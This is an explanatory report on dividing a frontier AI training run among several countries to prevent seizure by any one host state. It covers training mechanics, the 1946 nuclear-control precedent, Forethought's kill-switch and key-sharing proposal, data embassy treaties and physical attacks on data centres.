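# Splitting frontier AI training across countries so that no host state can seize or finish a run

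## How a large training run works and what can be divided between countries

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, takes thousands of specialised chips working together, often for months. Historically, those chips have been in one large data centre, and the host government can regulate the training, halt it or take it over. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would spread a single training run over data centres in several countries, so that no government could seize the whole run or finish it alone.

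Here, a split run is a single training run that sites in several countries carry out together. A site is one data centre, or a group of them in one country, that takes part in the run, and its host state is the government of that country. Seizure means that a host state takes control of a site by law, by force or through the company that operates it. Withdrawal means that a site stops taking part, whoever decides it. Completion means finishing the training without the other parties.

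The protection a split provides depends on what each site holds during training and how often the sites must exchange it.

### One step of training

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weights (or parameters). Text enters the stack as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well. It repeats a cycle called a training step hundreds of thousands of times.

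Each training step processes a batch of text, which in a large run is tens of millions of tokens. In the forward pass, the chips turn each token into a list of numbers and pass it through the model's layers in order, multiplying it by each layer's weights. The last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how wrong these probabilities were. For one token, it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

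The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first. For every weight, the chips calculate how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The result is the gradient, a list with one number per weight.

An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into new weights. The simplest one subtracts a small multiple of the gradient g from the weights w. But a single batch is a noisy sample of the data, and so many large runs use rules of the Adam family, which keep a memory of earlier batches. For each weight, Adam maintains a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of its square. Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, the update is:

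m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm / (√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ set how long the memory lasts, η (the learning rate) sets the size of the change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The next batch cannot start until the new weights are in place, because it uses them. More chips can make each step faster, but two countries cannot work on the first and second halves of a run at the same time.

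Chips fail often in a run of this length, so the operators regularly save the run's state. The saved copy, called a checkpoint, contains the weights, the optimizer's running averages (m and v) and some small items such as the step number and the position in the data. Anyone with a checkpoint, the training code, the remaining data and enough chips can resume the run from that point. The weights alone are enough to use the model or continue training it, though training is less smooth at first because the optimizer has to rebuild its averages.

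### The example run

All calculations from here on use one hypothetical training run, with round figures so that readers can check the arithmetic.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion |
| Shape | 128 layers, width 25,600 |
| Training data | 20 trillion tokens |
| Duration | 100 days |
| Computation | 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Batch | 60 million tokens |
| Steps | about 333,000, of about 26 seconds each |
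| Share of computing power | site A 50%, B 20%, C 20%, D 10% |

The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. A standard layer has about 12 × width² weights, which is 7.9 billion here, so 128 layers have just over a trillion.

The amount of computation follows from a rule of thumb: 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition during the forward pass. The backward pass costs twice that, because at each layer the chips work out both the gradient for the weights and the signal that the layer below needs. Six operations per weight per token, times 10¹² weights, times 2 × 10¹³ tokens, gives 1.2 × 10²⁶. The rule ignores some work that grows with the length of the text, but it is close enough. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a study of a far larger imagined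 run by a research institute that tracks AI development, 4 trillion active parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens go with a total of 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The rule gives 4.8 × 10²⁸. ("Active" matters because many current models send each token through only part of their weights. The example model uses all of them every time.)

Dividing 20 trillion tokens into batches of 60 million gives 333,333 steps. In a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each step can take 25.9 seconds. Bigger batches would mean fewer steps and so fewer exchanges between countries, but past a critical size, extra tokens in a batch improve the gradient very little. Epoch AI, extrapolating from work by Bergsma and colleagues, estimates that this critical size grows with roughly the square root of the dataset and reaches 1.1 billion tokens for a dataset of 2,000 trillion. The same rule gives 110 million for 20 trillion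 tokens, a dataset a hundredth as large. A batch of 60 million is therefore somewhat cautious, and it is close to the maximum of 63 million that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

At two bytes per weight, the finished model takes up 2 terabytes. A checkpoint with the weights and both of Adam's averages, at four bytes each, takes up 12 terabytes, which fits on a single large solid-state drive. If Epoch AI's assumptions about chips and power are scaled down to this run, it would need about 9,000 Nvidia chips of the GB200 generation and about 24 megawatts. Site D would have fewer than 900 of those chips. Companies spread training over several data centres mainly because one location cannot supply enough electricity. One location could supply 24 megawatts, so anyone who split this run would be doing it for political reasons.

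The example run is large by the standards of late 2026, but well short of the record. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ operations, about eight times as many as the example, according to *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article. GPT-4, from 2023, took about a sixth as many as the example. Epoch AI's summary of its own data still lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

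Yet a model can be at the frontier with less compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that total includes the later stages of training. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

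These comparisons are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30, and Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, complains that nearly all leading models of the past year have no estimate. A designer will probably also need to scale the example up, because Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

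The example covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) separates this from a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The second stage can matter a great deal. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Pretraining is still the right stage to study for a split because it is harder to spread out. Epoch AI makes the same choice for its hypothetical run and calls it a worst-case stress test.

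### Three ways to share the work, and how far apart they can be

A training run processes text in batches. Each batch passes in order through the model's layers, of which there are 128 in this example, and each layer applies its own weights. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors.

Suppose a model with 128 layers is trained at four sites, each in a different country. With data parallelism, each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data. The sites then exchange gradients and all apply the same update to their weights. Pipeline parallelism uses a single copy of the model and divides its layers among the sites. Each site sends its activations to the next, and gradients return along the same route. Tensor parallelism divides the weights within every layer among the four sites, which must combine their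 partial results before any layer can pass on its output.

Tensor parallelism has to stay inside a site because it requires too many exchanges between chips to work over long distances. A common scheme needs four exchanges per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so going forward and back through 128 layers takes 512 exchanges. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so each exchange over 5,000 kilometres takes at least 25 milliseconds. The 512 exchanges together take at least 12.8 seconds, during which the chips mostly wait, and a 26-second training step includes many such rounds.

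Pipeline parallelism tolerates delay better. Portions of the batch pass through the pipeline one after another, so the chips can keep working despite a delay of some hundredths of a second, provided the connection has enough bandwidth for all the intermediate results. Data parallelism needs the least communication, with one exchange of gradients per step. In the example, site A would process 30 million tokens of each batch, B and C 12 million each, and D 6 million. All four would finish at about the same time and then combine their gradients.

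According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model with two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's own design uses data parallelism between sites and pipeline and tensor parallelism within them. Low-communication forms of data parallelism, such as DiLoCo, reduce communication between sites by having each site train alone for many steps before they combine results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) treats it as an open question whether pipeline or tensor parallelism can make comparable savings.

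A full-copy split, which puts a complete copy of the model in every country, works best over long distances, but this is a problem if a host state might seize the copy it hosts. The alternative, a layer split, uses pipeline parallelism between sites so that each holds only some of the layers, but it has been demonstrated much less over long distances.

### One coordinator or none

Kryś and colleagues propose separate terms for two kinds of training across multiple sites. Distributed training uses physically distant pools of chips under one central coordinator, and their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Decentralised training uses chips that a community contributes, without a central coordinator. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained on chips on different continents over ordinary internet connections, though they note that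 no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised.

A split run is distributed training backed by several governments, though it doesn't fit their scheme perfectly. The scheme also sorts runs by the number of contributing parties and locations, and a split run has several of both, which would place it next to INTELLECT-1. But whether a run has a coordinator matters more here. Four governments that agree on a run know who takes part, settle in advance which software everyone uses, and can give some person or body the power to stop it. A network that admits new members without anyone's approval has nobody with that power.

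Kryś and colleagues also distinguish between a centralised algorithm, in which a single server merges everyone's updates, and centralised operation, in which one organisation assigns the work and monitors the machines. A split run could divide either the merging or the management between countries and keep the other in one place.

### What the parties can divide

Chips are the easiest thing to divide and can be split in any proportion, not only the 50-20-20-10 of the example. Training data is nearly as easy to divide. In a full-copy split, site D needs only its own tenth of the data, 2 trillion tokens, and a country that will not let certain records leave its territory can train on them there. A full-copy split cannot divide the weights, and a layer split can divide them only at the boundaries between layers.

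The synchronizer is the program that merges the sites' updates and holds the current shared weights. It can run at a single site, on which all the others then depend, or it can be spread across all the sites. In Epoch AI's design, the sites are connected in a ring and pass gradients to their neighbours until all have the same total, so in effect each site runs its own synchronizer.

A training run needs staff to restart it after a failure, notice when the loss behaves strangely and decide what to change. A government can give orders to any staff on its territory.

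The last thing to divide is the authority to start and stop the run. The parties can give it to one body, require several signatures, or let any one party halt the run, and they can set different rules for starting and stopping. They don't have to divide this authority the same way as the hardware. Suppose the chips are in four countries, but the synchronizer, the engineers and the stop command are all at site A. A's host state could then direct the entire run from its own territory as long as the other three sites stayed connected.

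## Who has proposed dividing the sites, and on what terms

The idea of spreading dangerous facilities over several countries, so that no host gains by seizing its share, dates from 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed it for nuclear facilities in March of that year. The report was written by a board of consultants, led by David Lilienthal, for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson that was preparing a policy for international control. Its main author was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, according to Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*.

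### Atomic plants in a "strategic balance"

The consultants wanted a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own and run everything that could lead to a bomb: uranium mines, plants that made fissile material, and research on explosives. Countries would keep the safer work under licence. The consultants thought inspection alone would not be enough. Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that peaceful and military production follow the same steps for much of the way, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. If only the Authority may run a plant that makes fissile material, a government that runs one is breaking the rules whatever its purpose.

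But an internationally owned plant still stands in some country, and that country has an army. The consultants therefore wanted the Authority's charter to fix where plants and stockpiles would go, so as to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. Their argument has four premises:

1. The Authority cannot defend a plant against the country around it. A UN guard would be little more than a token.
2. If one country seizes the plants on its territory, the others have similar plants and materials on theirs, so they need not fall behind.
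3. Nobody could mistake a seizure for anything else. It would be a clear signal of warlike intent, and the other countries could act against it, alone or together.
4. The seizing country would need a year or more to produce enough bombs to influence a war, which gives the others time to prepare.

Seizure therefore brings no immediate advantage, so a government has little reason to try it. The fourth premise depended on the Authority keeping stockpiles at its plants small and, where it could, "denaturing" the material, which meant contaminating it so that it would not readily explode but would still work as fuel.

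The scheme would assign the dangerous plants to countries for strategic balance, even if electricity or ore was cheaper elsewhere, though each host could choose the site within its borders. The balance would take years to build. The consultants assured American readers that some of the plants would remain in the United States throughout the transition, which would leave the country well placed if the scheme collapsed. In the meantime, other governments would have to keep relying on American goodwill.

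The 1946 plan aimed at parity between countries, whereas a split training run is meant to ensure that nobody can finish alone. Each atomic plant was complete and could work alone, so after a seizure every country would still have had the means to make bombs. The plan more closely resembles a full-copy split, in which every country holds the whole model.

The assumptions about warning and delay also apply poorly to AI training. Soldiers entering a reactor are hard to miss, but a host state could copy a 12-terabyte checkpoint without anyone abroad noticing. It also wouldn't need a year to use the copy, since a partly trained model runs as soon as someone loads the weights. Even for atomic material, the delay was less certain than it looked. Bernard Baruch, who took the plan to the UN, thought denaturing had raised false hopes, and Wu notes that 25 years later nobody had shown that it worked.

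### What became of the idea at the United Nations

Baruch, a financier and longtime presidential adviser, presented the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept most of the consultants' plan and added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would start destroying its bombs only after the system was in place.

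Some of the resistance to international ownership came from Americans. According to Wu, a mining engineer on Baruch's team doubted that any agency could manage all the world's uranium, and mining executives warned Baruch of trouble over wages and mixed nationalities. Another adviser, John Hancock, objected on behalf of private enterprise. Baruch gave way on the mines, proposing that the agency have "dominion" over them but not necessarily own them. President Truman would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

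The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". He argued that an agency that owned and managed plants inside a country would end up interfering in that country's internal affairs, and that the proposed inspections were incompatible with sovereignty. His counterproposal, made five days after Baruch's speech, would, unlike Baruch's plan, eliminate the bombs before setting up controls. US officials feared that without verification the Soviet Union could then build bombs in secret.

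In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted to approve a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

In its second report, of September 1947, the UN Atomic Energy Commission wanted nuclear plants and stockpiles distributed so that seizing them would give an aggressor as little military advantage as possible. It wanted the principles for this written into the treaty, rather than left to the international agency that would run the plants, because their location affected world security. An agreement on splitting a training run across countries could use that provision unchanged. The commission admitted deadlock in 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, two months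 after news of the first Soviet bomb.

The plan failed because governments disagreed over ownership, inspection, the veto and the order of disarmament. The balance of sites doesn't seem to have been a main point of dispute, so we can learn little from the plan's failure about whether a balance would have deterred anyone. The failure does suggest that governments can agree on where to put the plants and still fail to reach a deal overall.

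### Forethought's terms for an AI project

The fullest proposal for AI is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. A coalition of mostly democratic countries would develop it together and ban frontier training outside the project.

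The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding members. Every founding member's leader would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founding member a part, and two thirds of the members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

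Forethought says the switches and encryption are meant to guard against defection by the United States, for instance if it took full control of the data centres once AGI existed. Like the 1946 plan, the proposal is meant to protect against seizure by a host country, but it is mainly concerned with one host. It is unclear whether a kill switch would still work at a site the host had already taken.

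Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, suggests a known method for the encryption, Shamir's secret sharing. It works on any secret, but each share is as large as the secret itself, so it is practical to encrypt the weights in the ordinary way and share only the short key, s. With nine founders and a threshold of six, the project would choose five random numbers a₁ to a₅ and form

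f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

with all arithmetic modulo a large prime number. Each founder gets one value, from f(1) to f(9). Any six values determine the whole formula and therefore s. Five values fit every possible key equally well, so five founders who pool their shares learn nothing.

Under this rule, the United States could neither unlock the model nor keep it locked on its own, since six of the other eight founders could unlock it without American consent. Any four founders could block unlocking. The lock works better for a finished model in storage than for a training run in progress, because the chips need usable weights at every training step. Forethought qualifies its proposal with "if technically feasible".

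Votes follow a different pattern from keys:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
| Countries that follow the project's rules, whether or not they join | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% |

Only equity held by countries carries votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights or deploying a model, need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. If every share votes, the nine founders together have 67 percent of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision.

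The draft treaty in the appendix is weaker. It requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but drops the separate consent of the founders. If companies bought the entire 23 percent and only voting equity counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could take major decisions alone. The draft keeps the fifty-fifty division of computing power but omits the kill switches and shared encryption meant to protect it. It also allows the non-American half to be located in a single country.

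The voting scheme comes from Intelsat, the organisation that Western governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but that fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so that the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. From 1973 the American share could not exceed 40 percent. Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant state will sometimes accept limits on its vote, but not about the risk of seizure, because its satellites were in orbit and had no host state.

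The AI proposal comes from a note that is "more like work-in-progress" than Forethought's usual publications. Its author says the specifics are almost certainly wrong and does not plan to continue this line of research. The author tentatively thinks an international project is desirable, but has become more hesitant since first writing the note, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems safe.

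The author concedes that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for" the kill switches. A footnote describes a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own at any time if it believes others are breaking the agreement. Founders could no longer destroy each other's hardware, but this would remove much of the deterrent, because the United States would keep its own chips and half the computing power may be enough to continue more slowly.

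### Other plans with sites in several countries

Most recent proposals for multinational AI development also put computing sites in several countries, but for other reasons. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is written for "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and resources that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. By its figures, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. A country outside the two leaders can rent foreign AI and risk losing access, or do without and fall behind. Its 29 authors, several of them at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommend that bridge powers pool their computing power, researchers and data.

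They propose a "semi-distributed" structure with a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states. The number has to be small to bring enough talent together, and they expect concentrated computing power to keep a slight performance advantage. They want to avoid data centres in non-member countries, where a foreign government or company could cut off access, but nothing in the design protects the members from each other. As a model for cooperation, they cite French and British work on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and contributes to a shared model while keeping full control of its infrastructure. That control is attractive for sharing costs but close to the opposite of what preventing seizure requires, because members have little power over each other's centres and, in the standard form of federated learning, each centre also receives a copy of the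 shared model.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) imagines the European Union, Canada and Australia building their own frontier developer for about $500 billion over four years. He was writing in June, just after the US government had used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5. The developer would need around 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. It would have offices in several cities, partly to "reduce lump risk in one jurisdiction".

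That remark is about the organisation, however. Leicht would choose the countries that host the chips by how fast they can build, how much energy they have and whether their treasuries insist on local investment. He worries most that Washington will buy off a member with data centres and exemptions from export controls. His remedy is for members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure irrevocably in advance. This guards against withdrawal and might also discourage seizure, but a host willing to write off its investment would still have the building. Leicht leaves readers to decide whether the essay is a plan or proof that no such plan could work.

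The same month, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argued in *The Compute Coalition* for building AI infrastructure across the democracies, on the grounds that it will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead. Their goal is to increase capacity among allies, which is different from stopping one ally from taking over a joint run. Brundage treats distribution as optional in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, where he defines a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, as a single civilian effort that is "possibly physically decentralized".

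Among these AI proposals, only Forethought's combines a fixed division of sites with measures intended to stop a host from taking over the project. Supporters of multinational AI development therefore don't necessarily support splitting runs to prevent seizure.

### The case against

Forethought lists slowness among the main drawbacks of an international project compared with one run by the United States alone. More bureaucracy could cause the project to fall behind competitors, or to make mistakes that end in losing control of the AI. Abecassis and colleagues also want a structure that avoids the slow consensus-building that held back some earlier multinational projects. A satellite programme could tolerate the wait under Intelsat's 60-day rule, but 60 days is more than half of the 100-day example training run.

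Forethought notes that more participants could make information security harder. If every site holds a full copy of the model, each additional site gives a thief another chance to steal it. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 5 percent chance of stealing the weights from any one site, independently of the others. With four sites, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent. The real figure depends mostly on the weakest site, because a competent thief would start there. Splitting the model's layers across sites could reduce the risk, since the thief would need the layers from every site.

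The hardest objection to answer is that the leading state has little reason to agree. Under Forethought's terms, the eight other founders would receive 15 percent of the equity and invest in proportion, but half of the computing power would be on their territory. The United States would pay for much of the hardware abroad and give foreign leaders access to switches that disable the hardware at home. It already has about three quarters of the world's AI computing power, according to Abecassis and colleagues.

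Forethought lists inducements and threats that allies could use to persuade the United States. They could share the cost, supply researchers and guarantee it priority access to scarce chips. If it refused, they could withhold chips or the machines that make them, bar their citizens from American AI projects, or start a rival programme. The author acknowledges that many of these threats are far from anything governments would consider today, and expects them to become credible only if leaders believe that AI is about to improve explosively. The author thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as on the scale of electricity or the internet, in which case allies would have to rely more on offering to share costs.

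Intelsat is the best precedent for a leading state agreeing to a joint project. The United States could have built its own satellite system, and its allies had put no serious pressure on it. It chose a joint system because a purely American network would have spoiled the propaganda victory it wanted over the Soviet Union, and because it needed ground stations on foreign soil. A training run does not need foreign territory, and the example run would fit in a single American data centre. The other governments would therefore have to offer something else that the United States cannot easily get alone. Chipmaking equipment is the strongest candidate on Forethought's list.

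## How a host state can take a site, and what the split must prevent

A government can take control of a data centre far less visibly than it could take an atomic plant, and in some cases within about an hour. The methods differ in what the host gains and how much warning the other parties get.

### From nationalization to secret copying

Nationalization makes the government the owner. It needs a law or a decree, so the other parties will find out, often before the transfer. In February 2008, Britain nationalized the bank Northern Rock five days after announcing that it would, and it needed emergency legislation to move that fast.

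Emergency requisition is quicker because the government takes control and leaves the question of ownership for later. On 12 April 2025, the British parliament passed a law in one day that let ministers direct the Chinese-owned Scunthorpe steelworks and enter by force if necessary. The Dutch government took powers over the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia the same year. In the United States, an executive order under the Defense Production Act can force companies to disclose their capabilities and put government orders first, as Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. The other parties would probably hear of a requisition within a day, but perhaps not before it took effect.

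A regulator can leave the operator in place and tell it what to do. Even close allies may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Some of these orders are secret. In early 2025, newspapers reported that the British government had ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted files, under a law that barred Apple from confirming it. A site's operator could receive such an order and keep sending its gradients on time, and the other parties would notice nothing unusual unless the order changed the training itself or, like an export control, stopped the traffic.

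Pressure on staff can work within a day. The Washington Post later reported that in September 2021, Russian agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and threatened prison unless Google removed an opposition voting app within 24 hours. Google removed it. Under similar pressure, an engineer with administrator rights at a training site could copy the weights or switch off the logs. The other parties probably wouldn't notice unless sensitive commands also needed approval from someone in another country.

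A host state can stop a site at once by cutting its power or cables, and the other states would notice almost as fast. If every training step waits for every site, the exchange of gradients in the example run fails within 26 seconds. But from abroad, a deliberate cut looks much like an outage caused by a storm or a failed electrical transformer. A cut by itself only interrupts the run, but it could be the first step in a seizure, because a site without outside connections can't receive a command to erase itself, and the host can then work on the machines undisturbed.

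Secret copying is the hardest method to detect. A drive writing 3 gigabytes per second can store the example run's 12-terabyte checkpoint in 67 minutes. Someone can carry the drive out of the building, so the other parties see no unusual network traffic and the run continues as before. A careful host would copy the weights before requisitioning the site, and might have had them for weeks by the time the other parties saw a decree or soldiers.

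### Whether the law prevents a taking or only pays for it

Customary international law allows a state to expropriate foreign property, including a training site, if the taking serves a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and comes with compensation. Governments have long disagreed about how much compensation they owe. In 1938, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull demanded "prompt, adequate and effective" payment from Mexico, whereas a UN General Assembly resolution of 1962 requires only "appropriate" compensation.

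The compensation would be hard to calculate. Chips have a market price, but a half-trained model doesn't, and the money spent on it so far may reflect only a small part of its value to the government. Under a rule that goes back to the Chorzów Factory judgment of 1928, a state that takes property unlawfully must return it or pay its value. Returning a checkpoint would undo less of the harm than returning a building, because the state could keep copies.

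Customary law protects owners even less against the quieter methods. Tribunals often let states impose genuine, even-handed regulations without compensating the owner. Secret copying leaves the owner with everything it had before, so it would struggle to show an expropriation.

Investment treaties make it easier to claim compensation by letting a foreign company take the host state to arbitration without waiting for its own government to act. The process can be slow. Shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos began arbitration in 2005, won about $50 billion in 2014 and spent the following decade trying to collect it. A tribunal can tell a state to hold off while a case is pending, but cannot force it to comply. Under the ICSID Convention, the main treaty on investment arbitration, courts in other countries must enforce only the financial part of an award. Investment treaties protect only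 foreign investors, so they are little help if a local company owns the site. The prospect of a large award may deter a government with assets abroad, but otherwise the treaties only provide for compensation after a taking.

Domestic courts can sometimes reverse a seizure. President Truman seized most American steel mills in April 1952, and the owners got them back after the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. But 55 days is more than half the length of the example run and far longer than it takes to copy a checkpoint.

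Agreements on inviolable premises are meant to prevent entry. Under the 1947 agreement on the UN's New York headquarters, American officials may not enter to perform official duties without the Secretary-General's consent. If the power or water fails, the authorities must treat the UN's needs as equally important to those of essential US government agencies. An international organisation that owned the sites of a split run could ask each host for similar terms.

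Such an agreement probably does stop ordinary officials from taking a site. A creditor with a court order or a police officer with a warrant cannot enter, so only the government's leaders can decide to break in. If they do, the only police nearby who could stop them are the host state's own. In April 2024, Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president who was sheltering there. Mexico cut diplomatic relations and sued, but Ecuador kept him in custody.

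### Data embassies in Luxembourg and the Gulf

A data embassy extends this kind of protection to computers that one country keeps in another. In Allan (2026), *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion*, a Gartner analyst explains that a data embassy needs a treaty that grants immunity, while an ordinary foreign backup remains subject to the host's courts and warrants.

Estonia agreed the first such treaty with Luxembourg in June 2017. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put the treaty before Luxembourg's parliament, contains the text. Under the treaty, the premises are exempt from search and requisition, and no Luxembourg official, including soldiers and police, may enter without Estonia's approval. Estonia owns the equipment, which is immune from every form of legal process, and the stored data count as Estonian state archives. Luxembourg may not restrict the site's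 communications.

On paper, this rules out requisition, regulatory orders and deliberate cable cuts. But the treaty has gaps that would matter for a training run:

- Luxembourg can presume Estonia's approval to enter in a fire or another dangerous emergency that needs immediate action.
- The treaty gives no immunity to people, so it does not protect staff from pressure.
- Disputes go to three arbitrators. If the two governments have not completed the appointments after three months, either can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make them. The example run could be over before a tribunal existed.

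The termination rule is more useful. Either government must give 24 months' notice to end the treaty, so a host could not lawfully withdraw its protection during a 100-day run.

Estonia's chief information officer described the Luxembourg data centre to Euronews (2019) as "our territory, our jurisdiction". According to the memorandum attached to the Luxembourg bill, however, the data centre is not legally an embassy, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the treaty that protects embassies, does not apply. Luxembourg also has little use for Estonia's government records, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a host would treat a frontier model.

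Gulf states now want to host such sites as a business. Bahrain passed a data embassy law in 2018, according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*, and Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 has offered to host foreign governments' data. The idea is also spreading from stored records to computation. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes "digital embassies" in which a guest country's own law governs its computing as well as its data.

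The Saudi draft is in some ways more generous than the Luxembourg treaty. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* describes the three kinds of hub the draft would create. A foreign government runs a private hub, an authorised company runs an extended hub under that government's law, and a local provider runs a virtual hub under foreign jurisdiction. Private hubs and their staff would have near-diplomatic protection, and the kingdom would promise to safeguard the hubs' connections, according to Bird & Bird's *KSA*.

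But Saudi authorities could enter a private hub in a "national emergency", which is when a government would be most likely to want the site. They could also end an agreement because diplomatic ties had lapsed or in order to protect national sovereignty. Privileges would then continue for a transitional period. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law* gives this period as 120 days for virtual hubs, which is just long enough for the example run. For the other two kinds of hub, the treaty with each guest country would set the period. The draft had not become law when the law firm CMS wrote *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

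Internet Policy Review calls the data embassy "a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control". For a split run, that bet seems reasonable when the threat is a court or regulator, but poor when it is a head of government who believes the model will determine the balance of power.

Bostrom instead relies partly on incentives. He proposes that AGI companies sell shares widely, so that influential people in the host country would lose money if the government expropriated them. He also proposes that leaders repeatedly pledge to respect the companies' property, and that many of the data centres be built in other countries to make expropriation harder. These measures could prevent expropriation rather than just compensate for it. But Bostrom admits that AGI companies may be more exposed to it than defence contractors, because they could make enormous profits while employing few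 people, and voters may blame them for unemployment.

### Attacks by other countries

Brookings notes that no agreement with the host state can guarantee a site's physical safety, and events in the Gulf in 2026 have shown why. This is true even when the host is fully reliable.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* (2026), a commentary from a British defence institute, calls the strikes the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The Modern War Institute's *Data center warfare* reports that a later attack damaged an Oracle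 data centre in Dubai and that Iran declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets.

Amazon's Gulf sites were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), and some customers lost data permanently, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*. A split run that stored its checkpoints at only one site could lose everything in the same way. Hall (2026) also reports attacks on data centers in Russia and Ukraine in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*.

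The laws of war may not protect a training site. RUSI explains that an attacker may lawfully strike a data centre that does both civilian and military work if the expected military gain outweighs the civilian harm. Outsiders usually can't tell what a cloud company is hosting. Governments that jointly trained a frontier model would struggle to convince an enemy that its purpose was purely civilian.

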